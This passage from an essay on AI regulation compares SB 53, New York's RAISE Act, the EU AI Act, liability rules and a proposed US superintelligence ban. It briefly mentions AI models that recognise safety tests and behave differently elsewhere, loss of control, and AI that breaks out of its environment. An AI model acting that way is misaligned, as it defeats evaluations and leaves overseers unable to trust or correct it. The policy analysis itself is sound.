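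Duties to document risks matter partly because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a car that caught fire after a collision, Ford lost partly because of what its own staff had recorded. If the law requires a company to document a risk, failing to record it becomes a violation, and the company has more reason to fix what it finds.

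SB 53 gives California some information about models that the public never sees. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it hears about. These reports are the state's best means of learning what happens before release, when the incidents of July 2026 occurred.

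New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the limit on release, cut the largest penalty to $3 million, and added an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

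| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations that bring a model under the law | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents | Much the same as California's |
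| Time limit for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties available from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the Californian one.

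Even with higher penalties, process duties are limited because a developer can report only what it has looked for and managed to measure. A company can document a hundred tests in good faith even though the model has learned to recognise them as tests and may behave differently elsewhere. It can also produce thousands of pages that no official has time to read. Good evidence also doesn't settle how much danger is too much, so a law that requires reports but gives nobody the power to act on them may improve the record of a disaster without preventing it.

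Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the duties are a burden by noting that large developers had already promised to do much of this work. A small developer above the threshold may still feel the burden more than a large one does. They also answer the objection that the duties will lead to stricter rules, replying that evidence has this effect only if it persuades lawmakers, which seems right.

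### Broad principles that become specific later

A legislature can also require a result and leave the method open. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish principles, such as a requirement that advanced AI systems be safe and secure, from rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous abilities with a specific protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and specify exactly what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would make a system safer, but they are more expensive to enforce, and companies can't be sure when they have complied.

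Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and make them more specific over time. In the meantime, regulators and outside experts should closely watch how companies comply, and governments should urgently hire people who can judge the results.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, which includes reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The act doesn't specify which tests to run. A separate code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups, and published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

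The code requires developers to examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also sets time limits for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less urgent harms. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines mentioned AGI only in a footnote, but six years later loss of control was among the dangers that developers examine to show they are obeying a law.

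Companies don't have to sign the code, but they must meet the duties behind it. Those that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Unlike IEEE's draft chapter on AGI, the code is backed by a regulator, yet the experts can revise it without reopening the act. This arrangement therefore keeps much of the speed and knowledge that attract people to professional ethics.

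The approach depends on the regulator's judgment. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers know most about safety, that their interests differ from the public's, and that regulators have little expertise but can still judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The last assumption is doubtful. An official who couldn't have designed a test may not notice its flaws, and a company has an incentive to interpret a vague principle in the cheapest way. If governments don't hire the necessary experts, the largest developers' existing practices can end up defining what a principle requires.

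The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the code, developers should consider risk throughout a model's life, but a company whose unreleased agents attack somebody else's computers could argue that the act doesn't cover its tests.

### Triggers

A law can exist for years before its strict duties take effect, if they apply only to models that cross a set threshold. That threshold might be a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help, or the amount of computing used in training.

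Computing is much easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. If a model has *N* parameters, or weights, and trains on *D* tokens of text, the number of operations is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the European threshold but below the Californian one, so the developer would have duties only under the European law.

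The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need a tenth of that in about 3.3 years. It would be no less dangerous but would fall far below California's threshold. SB 53 helps a little by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run.

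Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process duties. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. A substantive limit needs a much better measure, because a mistake could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Their argument addresses part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but not his point about small models.

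It also matters who can change a law's threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act, designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and accept a developer's evidence that a model above it is safe enough. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

A model's ability is the better trigger in principle, since it is what people fear. But somebody has to test for it, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties could test badly or stop testing. A law could use the amount of computing to decide which models need an independent test, and the result of that test to decide which duties apply.

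### Expiry dates and reviews

People who fear that a bad early law will last for decades can ask for one that expires. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they have to reconsider it when they know more. A review clause is weaker because it only requires a report on how the law is working.

The US Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 under a law with a ten-year sunset clause, and let the ban lapse in September 2004. Doing nothing was enough to end it, even if legislators did not agree that it had failed. An AI law with the same clause might expire during a quiet year, while the danger was still growing. Companies that dislike the law would find it easier to block a renewal than to win a repeal.

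Scheduled reviews can come too late. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Shane Legg expects minimal AGI before the first deadline. A legislature could instead tie the review to events, such as a serious incident or a model passing a certain test. It could also make the reporting duties permanent and let only the expensive restrictions expire, because legislators would need the reports to decide whether to renew those restrictions.

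### Liability

A liability law does not require lawmakers to predict which precautions will work. It also gives developers who expect to pay for harm a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

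It also contains a defence under which a developer generally escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, but where it applies, liability is weakest for the dangers that nobody understands yet. Liability also has the older problem that no company can pay for a catastrophe.

Liability and documentation work better together. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed in early 2025. If courts could do this, a developer would have to explain why it had skipped a test that its rivals ran, and the standard of care could rise without a new statute. A careful company would gain from publishing its methods, because courts could adopt them as the standard for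 other developers.

### A ban on superintelligence

Under any of these kinds of law, someone who completes the paperwork and can pay the fines can still build a dangerous system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would prevent this.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar say it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and could review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*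 that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI, so the ban covers more than its title suggests. The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely confirm that a model met this definition by letting it try.

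The bill therefore also forbids "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

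Reason magazine objects that this would outlaw models already in use. In support of that objection, the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

The evidence on that point is less clear than either side suggests. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress came from well-specified tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier agents to do open-ended research instead, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A prosecutor could cite METR's finding against a developer, who could cite the rejected papers in defense, and the bill doesn't specify which kind of research counts. Developers would have to guess, and could go to prison if they guessed recklessly.

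Sanders and Casar might reply that they mean to stop today's most advanced systems, since they want a pause anyway. Under their summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a model with a forbidden characteristic might return after changes. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill a ban on much of current AI development, and voters should be told that.

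The case for prohibition is strongest if humanity would not survive its first serious mistake. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors made this case in *A Narrow Path* (2024). They argued that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people, and that humanity can't learn by trial and error if a failure would be fatal. They wanted governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years while science and institutions caught up. Their plan would prohibit some routes to it, including AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can break out of its environment. The precursor list in the American bill follows much the same logic.

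Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI also drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until proper safeguards exist. It raises the question of how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%.

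Anyone who accepts that figure has good reason to support a ban, even without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. For someone who puts the chance at one in a million, a ban would give up medicines and scientific discoveries for very little protection. A ban also requires more commitment than any other available policy, so Bommasani and colleagues' demand for strong evidence weighs more heavily against a ban than against reporting duties.

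Opponents add that a country which stops will lose to one that doesn't. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this is no reason to give up safety rules, because leads in AI don't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument for rules that slow a developer slightly, but it is less helpful to supporters of a ban in one country, since it implies that foreign developers would soon reach the same point. For this reason, Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but their domestic ban would not have to wait for an agreement.

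Better drafting could solve part of the definition problem. Inspectors can enforce nuclear rules because they can measure how enriched uranium is, but no similar measurement exists for whether a system "could lead to superintelligence". The expired assault weapons ban defined many guns by lists of features, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without the listed parts. A narrow list of AI abilities might fail in the same way, while a broad one would catch systems that nobody meant to forbid.

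Legislators could instead forbid specific conduct, such as letting an AI system train its successor without a named person approving each training run, or testing a model's hacking ability on a network connected to the internet. A court can decide whether somebody did those things without deciding how intelligent the system was. Casar now wants a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would first have to define it.

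### Control without a new statute

The federal government has meanwhile found ways to control advanced models without asking Congress. The executive order of June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The government's use of export controls against Anthropic that month makes it harder to call these reviews voluntary, because a company that knows officials can take its product off the market has a strong reason to agree to one. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Lawfare analysis of the episode describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

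This kind of control has advantages when a danger is poorly understood, because officials can act on evidence they couldn't safely publish and can reverse the decision when they learn more. It comes closer than any statute to the speed and flexibility of the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

However, it lacks most of the advantages of law. An American agency writing an ordinary regulation must publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them, as Tran and colleagues explain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from that procedure and from the usual court review. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a November 2026 article in The Information, reports that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary framework either. A developer can't find out in advance what would make a model too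 dangerous to release, and the public can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

Secrecy also makes favouritism possible. An administration could delay a company that had criticised it, or approve a dangerous model from one that had not, and outsiders would struggle to prove either. The next president could drop the arrangement in a day. Export controls concern access by foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that causes harm while its American developer is testing it in the United States.

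Congress could keep the speed and remove much of the secrecy. A short statute could let an agency suspend a model for 30 days on stated grounds, require the agency to publish its reasons once it was safe to do so, and let a judge review any extension. The agency would still act under uncertainty, but others could check its decisions.

### When soft law hardens

Binding rules often begin as promises or guidelines, as SB 53's safety frameworks and the grant conditions on recombinant DNA research did. Courts can also turn a widely accepted practice into a legal standard by treating it as the care that a reasonable developer takes. In each case, the voluntary stage helped lawmakers and judges see what was feasible before they required it.

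European carmakers' voluntary emissions target is an example of soft law that both delayed and prepared a statute. In 1998 their association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission said it would propose a law if they failed. By 2007 it was clear that they would miss the target. The average in 2008 was still above 150 grams, and in 2009 the EU adopted binding limits with fines. Manufacturers then met the 2015 target of 130 grams two years early in official tests, although cars emitted more on the road than in the tests.

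The promise postponed the law by about a decade, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close. But it had a numerical target, a deadline and an official body that measured the result, so nobody could dispute whether the carmakers had kept it. Most promises about AI safety have none of these. Congress has still not passed anything to replace the White House commitments of 2023. A company can truthfully say that it supports regulation in principle while regulation is postponed indefinitely.

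Soft law does the most damage when it becomes a reason to forbid anything stronger. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to stay ahead of China, but the Senate removed it. If it had become law, California and New York probably could not have enforced their acts, and little would have remained except voluntary commitments.

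A legislature can prevent a voluntary stage from lasting forever by deciding at the start what happens if it fails. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write binding rules itself if the experts did not finish an adequate code of practice by 2 August 2025. Companies that disliked the code therefore had little to gain from obstructing it. Congress could do the same with the White House Accord by making its minimum standards binding after a year, unless an agency found them inadequate and wrote better ones.
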